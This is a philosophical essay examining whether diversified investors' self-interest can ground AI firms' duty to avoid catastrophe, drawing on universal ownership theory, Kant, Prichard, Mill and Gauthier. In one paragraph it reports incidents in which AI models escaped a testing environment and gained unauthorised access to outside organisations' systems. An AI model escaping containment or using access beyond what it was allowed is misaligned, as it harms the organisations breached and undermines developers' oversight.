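# Whether investor self-interest is the right moral ground for AI firms' restraint

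## The argument that AI firms should avoid catastrophe for their investors' sake

Frontier AI firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. Many researchers fear that these models, or their successors, could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, economic collapse or human extinction. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, distinguishes three dangers: destruction by otherwise weak actors, a concentration of power among strong ones, and the loss of human control over AI systems. The last is probably the least familiar, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes two ways it could happen. A system far more capable than people might pursue the goal someone gave it without weighing anything else people value,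 or it might develop goals of its own.

The obvious reason for an AI firm not to cause a catastrophe is that a great many people would die. Some investors, lawyers and researchers argue that a catastrophe would also ruin the firm's investors, or at least those who own a share of the whole economy, and that a firm ought not to ruin its owners. This "investor argument" takes a theory that scholars of finance and company law first built for other purposes, then developed mostly around climate change, and applies it to AI.

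### Diversification, externalities and universal owners

Investors diversify by holding many different assets, so that the failure of any one costs them little. Diversification protects them well against idiosyncratic risks, which affect a single company or asset, such as a fraud, a fire or a failed product, but poorly against systemic risks, which affect assets across many sectors at once. SHARE's *Investor Briefing on Responsible AI* (2026) draws this distinction for institutional investors, the large organisations, such as pension funds, that pool other people's money and invest it.

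The argument also relies on the idea of an externality, a cost or benefit of a firm's activity that falls on others and is missing from the firm's accounts. Suppose a factory saves $10 million a year by emptying its waste into a river, and farms downstream lose $15 million a year in spoiled crops. The farms' loss is an externality of the factory. An investor who owns only the factory gains $10 million a year from the dumping, but one who also owns all of the farms loses $5 million overall, and so has a financial reason to tell the factory's managers to stop, even though the factory's own profit would fall. The factory's sole owner would benefit from ending the dumping if they owned more than two-thirds of the farmland, because their share of the farms' loss would then exceed the $10 million the factory saves. This calculation leaves out the illness of villagers who drink from the river and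 own no part of either business, unless it costs the factory or the farms money.

A universal owner is an investor so large and diversified that its holdings track the whole economy. The usual examples are pension funds, university endowments and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds). Hawley (2011) writes in *Towards a Fiduciary Capitalism Perspective on Business Ethics* that they hold "a representative cross section of their investment universe", and so their long-term interests largely coincide with those of the economy as a whole.

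This gives universal owners an unusual view of harm. Many investors already consider environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors when they value a company. Irvin (2022) explains how the two outlooks differ in *Universal Owners, Shareholder Primacy, and Stakeholderism*. An ESG investor sees a company's pollution as a risk to that company, because a regulator, a boycott or a change in social norms may one day make it pay. A universal owner already bears the cost, even if no regulator acts, because the same investor owns the assets that the pollution damages. *The Cambridge Principles* (2021), which the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published after a meeting of pension funds, endowments and experts, concluded that universal owners will prefer lower returns from a company if its pursuit of maximum profit would push costs onto the rest of their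 holdings.

### Three measures of what investors want

People who appeal to "investors' interests" may have any of three things in mind, and the investor argument depends on keeping them apart.

Firm value is the worth of one company's shares. In the river example, dumping the waste raises it.

Portfolio value is the worth of everything an investor owns. For the investor who holds the factory and the farms, dumping lowers it.

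Shareholder welfare is what shareholders want all things considered, including their concern for other people. An investor who owns no farms might still object to the dumping for the villagers' sake, and that objection counts toward shareholder welfare. The idea goes back to the 1970s, and the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have recently revived it.

Gosling (2024), in *Universal Owners and Climate Change*, is explicit that universal ownership theory is financially motivated, which separates it from shareholder welfare. A universal owner can oppose pollution solely to protect the value of their portfolio, without caring about anyone's health. Gosling also explains why the theory appeals to investors with social aims. Critics often accuse fund trustees who pursue social causes of breaching their fiduciary duty, the legal duty to look after the interests of the people whose money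 they manage. If the cause also protects the whole portfolio, the trustees can answer that the duty permits or even requires their action.

Firm value and portfolio value diverge in practice because a company's shareholders differ in their exposure to the externalities it produces. Irvin points out that an investor who is not a universal owner can avoid some or all of these externalities, so for that investor raising portfolio value nearly always means raising firm value. A universal owner cannot avoid them, and so may want the opposite of what other shareholders in the same company want from its directors.

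### The premises

The investor argument runs as follows.

1. A catastrophe caused by AI would damage the whole economy.
2. Diversified investors cannot escape damage to the whole economy.
3. So diversified investors lose more from the risk of catastrophe than they gain from any one firm's risk-taking.
4. Firms ought to serve their investors.
5. So AI firms ought to avoid causing a catastrophe.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition in the case of human extinction, since an extinct species has no economy. Kemp, Belfield and colleagues write in *Financing Our Final Hour* (2024) that "there are no shareholders, churches or universities in a collapsed civilisation." For lesser disasters, whether the premise holds is an empirical question that depends on how far the damage would spread.

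Premise 2 follows from the limits of diversification. An investor who expects one company to fail can sell its shares and buy another's, but if every asset is in danger, there is no safe one to buy. Kemp and colleagues cite a simulation of diversified portfolios in which investors could protect themselves against less than half of climate risk, and they argue that nobody can avoid a global catastrophe by picking stocks well.

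Premise 3 compares two quantities, and a made-up case shows how the comparison works. Say that one AI firm makes up 3% of a pension fund's holdings, and that releasing a dangerous model early would raise the firm's value by 10%. The fund would gain 0.3%. If a catastrophe would wipe out the fund entirely, the early release is a bad bet for the fund once it adds more than about 0.3 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. A founder whose whole fortune is in the firm would gain the full 10%, and on money alone would come out ahead until the added chance passed about 9%. In general, the risk is a bad one for an investor when

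*w × g < p × L*

where *w* is the firm's share of the investor's holdings, *g* the proportion by which the firm's value would rise, *p* the added probability of catastrophe and *L* the proportion of the holdings that a catastrophe would destroy. (This is an approximation, good for small numbers.) Diversification makes *w* small, and catastrophe makes *L* large. The argument relies on those two facts to make universal owners more cautious than the firms they invest in.

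Premise 4 is the only premise with an "ought" in it. The choice of measure also matters most here, because the first three premises are about portfolio value, while directors usually think about firm value. The argument therefore depends on firms serving their investors' interests across their whole portfolios. Irvin sketches a company purpose of this kind, called "Sustainable Growth Primacy". Managers would still answer to shareholders alone, but they would run the firm to contribute to long-term growth across the economy. However, as Irvin acknowledges, directors owe their duties to the firm, and when shareholders disagree, directors are in effect bound to side with those whose interests lie closest to the firm's own.

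The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic saw investors as a source of danger. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, both companies set out to shield their directors from shareholders' demands because they expected directors with that protection to take fewer risks with the technology. This is compatible with the investor argument, because the founders feared investors who want a higher firm value, while the argument appeals to investors who want to protect a portfolio. The same investors may well want both.

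### From fiduciary capitalism to catastrophic risk

The theory began with a change in who owns companies. In the early twentieth century, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described American corporations whose many scattered shareholders had lost control to managers. From the 1970s, ownership became concentrated again, this time in pension funds and mutual funds. Hawley and Williams (1997) reported in *The Emergence of Fiduciary Capitalism* that by the 1990s such institutions held more than half of the shares of the 1,000 largest US corporations.

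Gosling traces the concept of the universal owner to a 1996 book by Robert Monks and Nell Minow, and its development to a 2000 paper by James Hawley and Andrew Williams. Hawley and Williams wrote that a universal owner in effect owns the economy, and therefore bears the cost of any inefficiency and benefits from any improvement. Legal scholars later worked out what this implies for particular firms. Madison Condon used the example of an investor with stakes in both oil companies and food companies. The oil companies contribute to climate change, which harms the food companies, so the investor may do best by having the oil companies cut their emissions. Jeffrey Gordon emphasized reducing risk to the portfolio as a whole, and argued that this does not sacrifice investors' interests to society's.

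AI entered the literature in a 2021 book by Hawley and Jon Lukomnik, which listed it as a systemic risk alongside climate change, antibiotic resistance, deforestation, gender diversity and mining safety. These issues are very different, and Gosling notes that some on the political right suspect the theory is a way to bring progressive causes into investment under another name.

Ellen Quigley, a researcher at Cambridge, added what her abstract calls "a catastrophic risk lens" to the argument in *Universal Ownership in the Anthropocene* (2019, revised March 2026). Earlier writers had mostly considered costs that mount up steadily, such as lost efficiency or pollution. Quigley drew attention to fat-tail events, which are extreme outcomes that occur more often than a normal bell curve would predict and can account for much of the total expected loss. A fund that plans only for ordinary bad years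 will overlook these events. A follow-up paper, *Universal Ownership in Practice* (2020), argues that because investors cannot diversify away from threats to the whole system, they can reduce those threats only by changing what happens in the real economy. They might do this by supplying or refusing new capital, or by using their rights as owners forcefully, but not by selling shares to another investor.

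Quigley also narrowed the class of investors to whom the theory applies. A pension fund owns its assets but often hires an asset manager to handle them, and the largest managers run index funds that hold nearly every listed company. Irvin counts the operators of such funds, including BlackRock, as universal owners, though less complete ones. Quigley distinguishes them from universal owners and calls them "universal managers", because Quigley thinks their incentives discourage them from dealing with climate change and other catastrophic risks. If so, universal owners are paying managers whose conduct damages the owners' long-term interests.

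Quigley then joined Luke Kemp, Haydn Belfield and others to ask why investors in general should care about global catastrophes, which they define as events ranging from the death of 10–25% of the world's population to human extinction. Their chapter grew out of the campaign to make universities sell their fossil-fuel shares. Kemp and colleagues searched some 15,000 papers on catastrophic risk for work on corporate governance or business ethics and found only one relevant paper, which did not address catastrophic risk directly. They then classified the reasons investors have, or could have, for acting.

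| Ground | Kind | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical obligation not to cause or support serious harm | Ethical | All investors, for all global risks |
| Legal considerations | Legal | Varies by country and type of institution |
| Survival of the institution | Not profit, but still the institution's own interest | Institutions meant to last indefinitely |
| Profitability, including reputation | Financial | Varies by risk and market |
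| Avoiding losses from future regulation or stigma | Financial | Varies by risk and market |
| Universal ownership | Financial | Heavily diversified investors |

Only the first row is ethical in the ordinary sense. Kemp and colleagues say of it that funding or profiting from endangering future generations is immoral, whatever the threat. The investor argument rests on universal ownership, which applies to only some investors. The chapter's closing recommendations follow the same division. The chapter recommends that all institutional investors take a "Financial Hippocratic Oath" not to contribute to global risk through their investments. It recommends that those with a special exposure, including universal owners, also pledge to use their investments to protect the world, so self-interest adds a second commitment to the ethical one.

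The chapter was tentative about advanced AI. Kemp and colleagues rated investors' leverage over it as "medium" and knew of no campaign to redirect investment away from dangerous systems. They thought such a campaign would have trouble separating good companies from bad ones, because the companies doing the riskiest work were often also doing the safety research.

### The argument in 2026

By 2026 the sums at stake had grown. In *What do investors believe about AI?*, Caldecott (2026) calculated that Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceXAI made up about a fifth of the MSCI World index, a standard measure of large companies' shares in developed countries. Anyone with an ordinary global index fund therefore had a large stake both in AI's success and in avoiding disaster.

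Alex Friedman (2026) made the most ambitious use of the investor argument in May, in *How Many AI Regulators Has the Pope?*. Friedman, a former chief financial officer of the Gates Foundation, was responding to an encyclical in which Pope Leo XIV warned that AI without guardrails could subjugate humankind. He admired the warning's moral force but doubted that the Church would set the world's technology agenda. He was no more hopeful about governments, with the United States and China competing for the lead, so he turned to investors. By his figures, sovereign wealth funds, public pension systems and large endowments manage more than $75 trillion, about 70% of world GDP.

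Friedman argues that taking more risk can be rational for a technology company if it brings a competitive advantage, and for a state if it shifts the balance of power. But for institutions that own much of the world economy, "a calamitous failure anywhere leads to loss everywhere". Friedman concludes that these institutions should form a compact and treat existential risk as a binding category in their investment rules. They would then provide money only to companies and asset managers that meet set standards of AI oversight.

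The members would first agree on what to measure, such as whether a company undergoes independent safety audits and whether humans oversee AI's part in critical decisions. Asset managers would report on these points. The members would combine the reports and pass them to a neutral nonprofit, which would publish anonymous benchmarks so each fund could compare its exposure with its peers'. Companies in high-risk fields would have to pass safety audits before raising money from members. Friedman takes the model from American insurers, who set up a shared body in 1971 to pool their data on losses because no single insurer had enough to price complicated risks accurately.

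Friedman insists that the compact "is not a values initiative". Friedman argues that ESG investing failed partly because critics could portray it as advocacy disguised as fiduciary duty, whereas the compact would manage a financial risk to every asset its members own. Yet the essay ends by giving the funds a very large role: "It falls to them to do what religion and government cannot."

Angelo Calvello, a trustee of an Illinois police pension fund, made a more modest case in Institutional Investor that summer, starting from two security failures. In July two OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Calvello reasoned that if the developers' own safety staff noticed such events only afterwards, outside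 investors can see very little. Trustees would never buy a bond without a credit check, but most have no comparable check for frontier AI, which Calvello called a "due-diligence gap" rather than a "values gap".

Calvello wants trustees to ask their fund managers who outside a company can verify its controls, how quickly anyone would learn that a control had failed, and whether the company has ever used its authority to halt a deployment. Calvello argues that trustees who don't ask may breach their fiduciary duty. Much of this argument concerns the danger to particular holdings, and so firm value, whereas Friedman relies on portfolio value throughout. But both present safety to investors as a financial matter and explicitly deny that it is a matter of values.

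It is hard to tell how many investors agree. Caldecott found that few had worked out what they believe about AI, and describes seven types of investor. "Safety first" investors put catastrophe from frontier AI ahead of other concerns, while another type worries most about moving too slowly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* reports on roundtables about what investors could realistically do.

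### Where the argument is open to dispute

The most basic doubt concerns premise 4. A wish not to lose money is a prudential reason, meaning one based on a person's own interests, and it is unclear how such a reason could make causing a catastrophe wrong. The premises also mention only harm to investors and leave out any wrong done to the public. The same omission occurs in law as well as in ethics, for example in a shareholder's lawsuit against Meta's directors over harm to diversified portfolios.

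Premise 3 depends on investors' gains and losses favouring caution, so a defence of it must address cases in which a gamble with other people's lives would leave a diversified investor richer. Even where the calculation favours caution, some people's interests count only indirectly, through someone else's losses or sympathies. Non-investors, including many of the world's poor, have no investments to lose. Future people are in a similar position, and extinction would also prevent them from ever existing.

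A supporter could accept all of this and still use the argument, arguing that it persuades people whom moral appeals don't. Evidence is needed to determine whether it does, or whether talk of returns weakens the moral appeal. Premise 4 also raises a legal question, since company law and newer AI rules determine how much weight directors may give to investors when safety is at stake.

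## Prudential reasons and moral reasons

The investor argument draws a conclusion about what AI firms ought to do from what investors stand to lose, so it has to move from prudential reasons to moral ones. A pension fund that fears for its holdings has a prudential reason to want AI firms to be careful, because its own interests are at stake. A moral reason rests on what a person owes to others, or on what matters regardless of whose interests are at stake. Someone who thinks it is wrong for firms to gamble with strangers' lives has a moral reason to want the same care.

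In *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), the philosopher David Gauthier supposes that he is more likely to survive if a nuclear waste site is put in the Antarctic than if it is put in Allegheny County, where he lived. On his view, this gives him a reason to prefer the Antarctic, but it gives other people a reason only if their own chances improve too. G. E. Moore, an earlier philosopher, would have said that if Gauthier's survival is good at all, everyone has a reason to promote it. Prudential reasons work the way Gauthier describes. Many moral reasons work the way Moore describes, but some don't. For example, a woman who has promised to feed her neighbour's cat has a reason to feed it that a passer-by lacks. Whether a reason is prudential or moral therefore depends on whose interests or claims it rests on, not on how many people have it.

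Prudential reasons in this sense can concern outcomes decades away, and they are often reasons to treat other people well. The same fact can also give people both prudential and moral reasons, which is probably why they confuse the two. For example, the prospect of a catastrophe gives an investor a prudential reason to fear it and everyone a moral reason to prevent it.

### Ground, motive, incentive and sanction

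A driver slows down outside a school. The ground of her duty to do so, the fact that makes speeding there wrong, is that children might die if she sped. Her motive, the consideration that actually moves her, is the thought of a speed camera she has noticed. She also has an incentive, a feature of her situation that makes slowing down worth her while, because her insurer charges careful drivers less. The fine a court can give her for speeding is a sanction, a penalty that someone imposes for breaking a rule. If the council removed the camera, she might lose her motive, but speeding would endanger the children as much as before.

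Suppose two AI firms, Ledger and Haven, each plan the same training run, the long computation that produces a new model. Safety staff at both firms conclude that the run would raise their firm's value by 10% and add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. Both boards cancel the run permanently. Ledger's directors cancel because most of the firm's shares belong to diversified funds which, like the pension fund in the earlier example, would gain only 0.3% from the run and lose everything in a catastrophe. Haven's directors cancel because the run might kill people who never agreed to bear the risk.

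| Term | Meaning | In the two firms |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | What makes going ahead wrong | The same at both, since the run and its dangers are the same |
| Motive | What moves the directors to cancel | Investors' losses at Ledger, the danger to people at Haven |
| Incentive | What makes cancelling worth the directors' while | The same at both if, say, large shareholders reward caution equally |
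| Sanction | What someone would do to the directors for going ahead | The same at both if the same laws and courts apply |

Only the motives have to differ. Ledger's directors may also hold a different belief about the ground for restraint, but believing it does not make it true. A portfolio loss is closer to a hangover after a night of drinking than to a sanction, because nobody imposes it.

The investor argument concludes that firms *ought* to avoid catastrophe. If investors' losses are supposed to explain why, the argument treats them as the moral ground for restraint. A supporter might instead claim only that the losses are a useful incentive. A moral philosopher has no particular reason to dispute that, but it does not explain why firms ought to avoid catastrophe.

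### When the rewards disappear

One way to test whether a reward is the ground of a duty is to take the reward away. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon asks Socrates to consider justice in this way. He sorts good things into three classes. People welcome harmless pleasures for their own sake, value health both for itself and for its results, and accept medical treatment only for its results. Most people, he says, put justice in the same class as medical treatment. He tells of Gyges, a shepherd who found a ring that made him invisible and used it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the kingdom. According to the argument, a just man and an unjust man who both had such rings would soon behave alike. Glaucon does not believe this himself, but he wants Socrates to refute it by showing what justice is worth without its rewards.

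Invisibility would do little to help Ledger. A thief with the ring escapes punishment because punishment depends on discovery, whereas a catastrophe destroys the portfolio even if nobody learns who caused it. In this respect the investor argument is sturdier than an appeal to reputation or the fear of lawsuits. Ledger would be tempted if its investors were protected from the loss, for example because the catastrophe would mostly strike places where they own little. With the figures above, the run becomes a good bet for the funds as soon as a catastrophe would destroy less than 30% of their holdings, because a 1% chance of losing 30% is an expected loss of 0.3%, exactly what they stand to gain. Below that point Ledger's directors lose their reason to cancel, but Haven's keep theirs, since as many people might die as before. However often real cases look like this, the possibility shows that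 the two boards were responding to different facts.

Glaucon's brother Adeimantus also complains that parents and poets praise justice only for the good name and prizes it brings, so a clever child will conclude that he should seek a reputation for justice. If they had praised justice itself, he says, "every one would have been his own watchman". Similarly, staff at AI firms who are told that safety matters for investors' sake may attend to the kind of safety that investors can see. Whether people respond this way is an empirical question that Plato's dialogue cannot settle.

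Immanuel Kant's *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785) describes a prudent shopkeeper who, where there is plenty of trade, charges everyone a fixed price, so that even a child can buy from him safely. His customers get honest service, but he gives it for his own advantage. Kant considers such agreement with duty "only very contingent and uncertain", because a principle that is not moral will sometimes lead to the right act and often to the wrong one.

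Ledger's directors could improve on this by adopting a rule. Kant gives the example of someone in difficulty who might gain by making a promise they don't intend to keep. Losing others' trust can hurt them more than the lie helps, so the prudent course may be to make a habit of keeping promises. Ledger's board could similarly resolve never to start a dangerous run, reasoning that directors under commercial pressure will miscalculate the odds. The two firms would then behave very similarly. But Kant points out that such a rule still rests on fear of consequences, and that breaking it "may often be very advantageous". If a colleague brings Ledger's directors a case in which breaking the rule really would benefit the firm, they can do little except doubt the colleague's calculations.

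### Wanting to comply and having to

Even if there were no exceptions, and whatever endangered the public also ruined investors, it would not follow that the ruin of investors is what makes endangering the public wrong. The classic argument for this is in H. A. Prichard's *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912). Prichard imagines a person who has grown tired of their duties and asks why they should keep their engagements at a loss to themselves. Many philosophers have answered that keeping them will make the person happier. Prichard objects that even if this is true, it "only makes us want to keep them". Such an answer can only make the person willing, as a doctor makes us willing to take a medicine by explaining that it will cure us, but the person had asked whether they were really obliged.

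Prichard thinks Plato made this mistake too, since Socrates ends up defending justice by arguing that it benefits the just. On this reading, Socrates offers Glaucon a better reward, one that does not depend on being seen to be just, when Glaucon needed something other than a reward. Hurka (2014) argues in *Underivative Duty* that Prichard's most important views were not original to him, but that he often stated them most forcefully and defended them best.

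Applied to Ledger, the objection is that the portfolio calculation shows the run to be a bad investment, and therefore foolish, but doesn't show that it is wrong. Prichard draws this contrast in a footnote about pain. We would call someone foolish, but not wrong, for hurting themselves for no reason, whereas we would call it wrong to hurt another person. An investor who risks their own fortune on a reckless AI firm is like the person who hurts themselves. If the run is also wrong, something other than the investor's loss must explain why.

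Prichard also denies that good results can be the ground of a duty. He thinks we grasp our obligations directly once we know the facts, much as we grasp that a three-sided figure must have three angles. This is far more contested than his point about self-interest. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the happiness they produce, hold the view he rejects here, but they can still accept that point.

He also distinguishes duties by the relations behind them. The duty to pay a bill arises because the customer ordered the goods. The duty not to hurt another person's feelings requires no history between the two people, only that both are human beings in the same world. Directors' duties to investors are of the first sort, since they arise from taking a job and taking money. The duty not to kill strangers is of the second sort, and Haven's directors would have it even if they had never met or hired the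 people at risk, or sold them anything.

Prichard's theory has little to offer a board that remains unmoved. His remedy for real doubt about a duty is to get into the situation that gives rise to it, or imagine it vividly, and then think about it morally. He has no further argument for directors who have done that and still feel nothing. The investor argument gives them something to think about, which is a reason to use it but not to accept its account of what is wrong.

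### Whether the motive matters

None of this shows that Ledger did anything wrong. Kant's shopkeeper does what duty requires but lacks moral worth, the special merit of doing right because it is right. Prichard says more bluntly that if we pay our bills only from fear of the county court, "we shall still have done what we ought".

John Stuart Mill gives the best-known defence of this position in *Utilitarianism*. He holds that someone who saves a drowning person does what is morally right, whether they act from duty or in the hope of payment. In his view, ethics has to tell us what our duties are, but it need not require us to do everything from a feeling of duty. People do most things from other motives, and there is nothing wrong with that as long as they break no rule of duty. By this standard, Ledger's cancellation is as right as Haven's because it spares the same people the same danger.

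J. Llewelyn Davies, a clergyman, replied with the example of a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him. The tyrant pulls the enemy out in order to torture him, and Davies thought the motive must matter in such a case. Mill answers that Davies has confused motive with intention. The intention is what a person wills to do, and the motive is the feeling that makes them will it. The tyrant intends a rescue followed by torture, which is a different act from a rescue. Similarly, if Ledger's directors called off the run while planning to restart it once their investors had sold out, they would intend a postponement, and Mill could judge that more harshly than a real cancellation. If the directors intend to cancel for good, as in the original case, only the motives differ, and the two acts are equally right.

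Mill concedes that motive makes a great difference to what we think of the person, especially when it reveals a settled disposition likely to lead to good or harmful acts later. So he has grounds for trusting Haven's directors further than Ledger's. This brings him close to Kant's worry about the shopkeeper, although Mill values the better disposition largely for what it leads to, while Kant values acting from duty in itself.

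Kant would also withhold esteem from Haven's directors if they cancelled because the thought of the deaths distressed them. They would have acted from sympathy, which in his view "deserves praise and encouragement, but not esteem". To earn esteem, they would have to act from duty. Kant tests the principle behind an act by whether everyone could adopt it as a universal law, and he rejects a principle because it fails this test, not because of the harm it does. Many readers will find this too severe. A director who refuses to endanger people because she has pictured them seems to have noticed the right thing, whatever she thinks about universal laws.

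Supporters of the investor argument could borrow a good deal from Mill. He wanted laws and social arrangements to align each person's interest as nearly as possible with the interest of the whole, and an economy in which recklessness costs shareholders money is such an arrangement. But he would not accept investors' self-interest as the moral ground for restraint. His standard counts the happiness of everyone concerned and gives the agent's own happiness no more weight than a stranger's. Investors' losses would count against the run as harms to some of the people it affects, alongside the deaths of others who own nothing.

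### Deriving morality from self-interest

Gauthier challenges Prichard more directly by trying to show that self-interest can justify morality. Before he came to this view, he argued in *Morality and Advantage* (1967) that someone who needs a non-moral reason to be moral cannot have one.

The 1967 paper takes the case of two nations that agree to disarm. Each ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 (best) to 4 (worst):

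| | The other nation keeps the pact | The other nation breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| This nation keeps the pact | 2 | 4 |
| This nation breaks the pact | 1 | 3 |

If each nation can see what the other does, a breach by one will lead to a breach by the other, and both will move from their second choice, mutual compliance, to their third, mutual cheating. Each therefore has a prudential reason to keep the pact. If breaches are secret, each has a prudential reason to cheat, because it does better by cheating whether or not the other cheats. Both then cheat and end up with their third choice instead of their second. Two AI firms that promise each other to avoid dangerous training runs would be in the same position, to the extent that they could train models unobserved.

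Gauthier then imagines "prudent but trustworthy" nations, which resist the temptation to cheat as long as the pact as a whole is worth having. One of them unexpectedly invents a missile defence. It would now do better if both sides broke the pact than if both kept it, so its limited trustworthiness gives it no reason to keep the pact. A fully trustworthy nation would still keep its word. At best, Ledger's directors resemble the prudent but trustworthy nation, because their commitment lasts only while their investors are exposed. The paper adds that even trustworthy parties of this sort may have no concern for fairness.

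By 1983 Gauthier had changed his mind. "I was wrong", he told his audience at Stanford, and he offered a way out. One of his examples illustrates the difficulty. Ten people can each pay $5 for something that gives each of the ten $1. If *n* of the others pay, a person who also pays ends up with *n* − 4 dollars (*n* + 1 − 5), and a person who doesn't pay ends up with *n*. Each person is therefore $4 better off not paying, however many others pay. So nobody pays, although each would have been $5 better off if they all had. He thinks pollution has the same structure.

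His solution is to consider what sort of person to be, rather than what to do in each case. A conditional cooperator cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, but not with people she expects to cheat. Other cooperators who can read her character will deal with her on good terms, but they will not offer those terms to an egoist, whom they expect to cheat. She gives up some gains from cheating but gets opportunities that the egoist never has. An egoist therefore benefits from becoming a cooperator, and since a real cooperator keeps her agreements even when cheating would benefit her, this choice is "the egoist's last act as an egoist". The reasoning does not depend on building a reputation, so it applies even to someone who will face only one such situation in their life.

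Gauthier's argument depends on people being able to tell cooperators from cheats, and on there being enough cooperators. The obvious objection is that an egoist should only pretend to cooperate. Gauthier replies that other people may be too good at detecting pretence, or that keeping it up may be too great a strain, but he grants that pretending would be rational in some circumstances. This is a significant concession in the case of AI firms, because outsiders can see so little of what happens inside them.

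Gauthier later developed the theory in *Morals by Agreement*, which one review, *Glaucon's Problem*, discusses as a response to Plato's puzzle. On this theory, moral rules are the terms that rational people would accept in a bargain over how to share the gains from cooperation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, each person compares what they give up with the most they could have hoped for, and the fair terms are those that make the largest such concession as small as possible. Nobody may bring to the bargain anything they gained by making others worse off. In 2013 Gauthier dropped the bargaining model and proposed instead that rational cooperators would choose the outcome in which the person who gets the smallest share of their possible gains gets as large a share as possible.

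Gauthier would probably tell Ledger's directors that they have a prudential reason to become more like Haven's, at least towards people who would reciprocate. But this doesn't support the investor argument as it stands. Gauthier's bargain needs the agreement of everyone who takes part, so the people endangered by the run would have a say in the terms, while the investor argument gives a say only to investors. A firm that grew rich by endangering people without their consent would also seem to break his rule against profiting by making others worse off, and the objection would be to what the firm had done to those people.

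Gauthier's theory also has a gap, because its bargain includes only people who can contribute to cooperation or threaten to upset it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this may leave out severely disabled people, the global poor and animals. It also reports the philosopher Anita Superson's objection that Gauthier answers people who ask why they should act morally, but not those who think it is enough to do the right thing without any moral motive, which is a position Ledger's directors could take.

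A narrower form of Prichard's objection also still applies. Gauthier can explain why a selfish person would want to become someone who sincerely keeps agreements. Once changed, that person no longer acts for gain, which is a real improvement on the honest shopkeeper. But the theory ultimately explains why killing a stranger is wrong by what the killer could have gained from a world of mutual restraint, and the stranger's death seems a better explanation.

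### Managers act for other people

So far, Ledger's directors could have been protecting their own money, but managers mostly look after other people's. Suppose that Ledger's chief executive owns no shares and has a fixed salary, and that she cancels the run because retired teachers have entrusted their savings to the funds that own the firm. The teachers have a prudential reason to want the run cancelled, but her reason is at least partly moral, because she has accepted a position of trust and breaking that trust would wrong the people who depend on her. It is therefore too quick to dismiss the investor argument as an appeal to selfishness.

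The economist Milton Friedman (not the Alex Friedman who proposed the investors' compact) relied on this kind of trust in his 1970 essay *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*. He argued that an executive is an employee of the owners and must run the business as they wish. Executives who spend the company's money on good causes are, in his view, spending money that belongs to shareholders, customers or workers. In effect they levy a tax and decide how to spend it, though nobody elected them. Friedman's central complaint is about the misuse of authority, although people often read the essay as a defence of greed.

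Milton Friedman said that owners will *generally* want as much money as possible. If most of the owners are diversified funds that want less risk across their whole portfolios, his principle that executives should do what owners want appears to require the executive to reduce that risk, even if doing so lowers the firm's own profit. A supporter of the investor argument can therefore cite Friedman in support.

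He also held that the executive must obey the law and what he called ethical custom, and must compete without deception or fraud. These limits do not come from the owners' wishes. Their reach is less clear, because his examples of improper spending included cutting pollution by more than the law requires or the company's interests justify. If Haven's owners wanted the run, no law forbade it, and its directors refused, someone could use that example to accuse them of spending other people's money to ease their own consciences. One could reply that a one-in-a-hundred chance of mass death violates ethical custom if anything does. That seems right, but the public's protection then depends on how much of morality "custom" covers.

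In *Business Ethics and Stakeholder Analysis* (1991), the philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster tried to define more exactly what managers owe to outsiders. He separated finding out how a decision would affect stakeholders, the people whom a company affects or who can affect it, from deciding what to do with the findings. Ledger and Haven could commission the same report on how many people might die, and their directors could study it with equal care. Ledger's directors would use it as a guide to market losses and lawsuits. This is strategic concern, which treats people outside the firm as forces that may help or hinder its owners. Haven's directors care about the people in the report for their own sake.

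Goodpaster also saw the opposite danger, that managers who treated every stakeholder as they treat shareholders would betray the special trust shareholders had placed in them. His solution was to keep a special duty to shareholders while recognising that managers also have ordinary moral duties to everyone else, such as duties not to harm or cheat them. Haven's directors can accept this, since they can think it wrong to risk killing the public without thinking they must run the company for the public's benefit.

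Thomas Donaldson and Lee Preston drew a related distinction in *The Stakeholder Theory of the Corporation* (1995). An instrumental theory says that companies will do better on usual measures such as profit or growth if they look after their stakeholders. A normative theory says that stakeholders' interests deserve consideration for their own sake. An instrumental theory can turn out to be false, and Donaldson and Preston did not find the evidence for it at the time compelling. They argued that the normative theory was more basic. In their terms, the investor argument gives a normative reason to consider investors' interests but only an instrumental reason to consider anyone else's.

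### The limits of a duty to investors

The chief executive's duty to the teachers does not seem to explain why she must not endanger other people. Suppose that Ledger's founder buys all the shares with her own money and manages the company herself. She now has no outside shareholders to betray, but the run is as dangerous as it was the day before, and it would be very odd if the purchase had made it permissible. Whatever forbids the founder to go ahead was presumably there before the purchase, and it forbade the chief executive as well.

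The same point holds for the authority that investors give to managers. Goodpaster appealed to an old legal maxim that nobody can give what they do not have. A shareholder who may not poison a river cannot authorize a manager to poison it for them. Donaldson and Preston similarly claimed that property rights themselves include limits on harmful uses. A duty to serve investors is therefore a duty to serve them by acceptable means, and promising investors to use other means does not make those means acceptable. Deciding which means are acceptable requires a prior view of what people may do to others.

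A defender of the investor argument can fairly reply that an act may be wrong for more than one reason. If the chief executive went ahead with the run and disaster followed, she would be to blame for the teachers' lost pensions as well as for the deaths. But if the run were likely to enrich the teachers, her duty to them would no longer count against it, and that duty still couldn't entitle her to put anyone else's life at risk.

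## Harming shareholders and wronging the public

If Ledger's run ended in disaster, the retired teachers could accuse its chief executive of betraying their trust. A stranger who had never heard of Ledger and owned no shares could accuse her of gambling with their life. The investor argument explains the teachers' accusation but not the stranger's, because it allows that the firm might harm the stranger but not that it might wrong them.

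### Harms and wrongs

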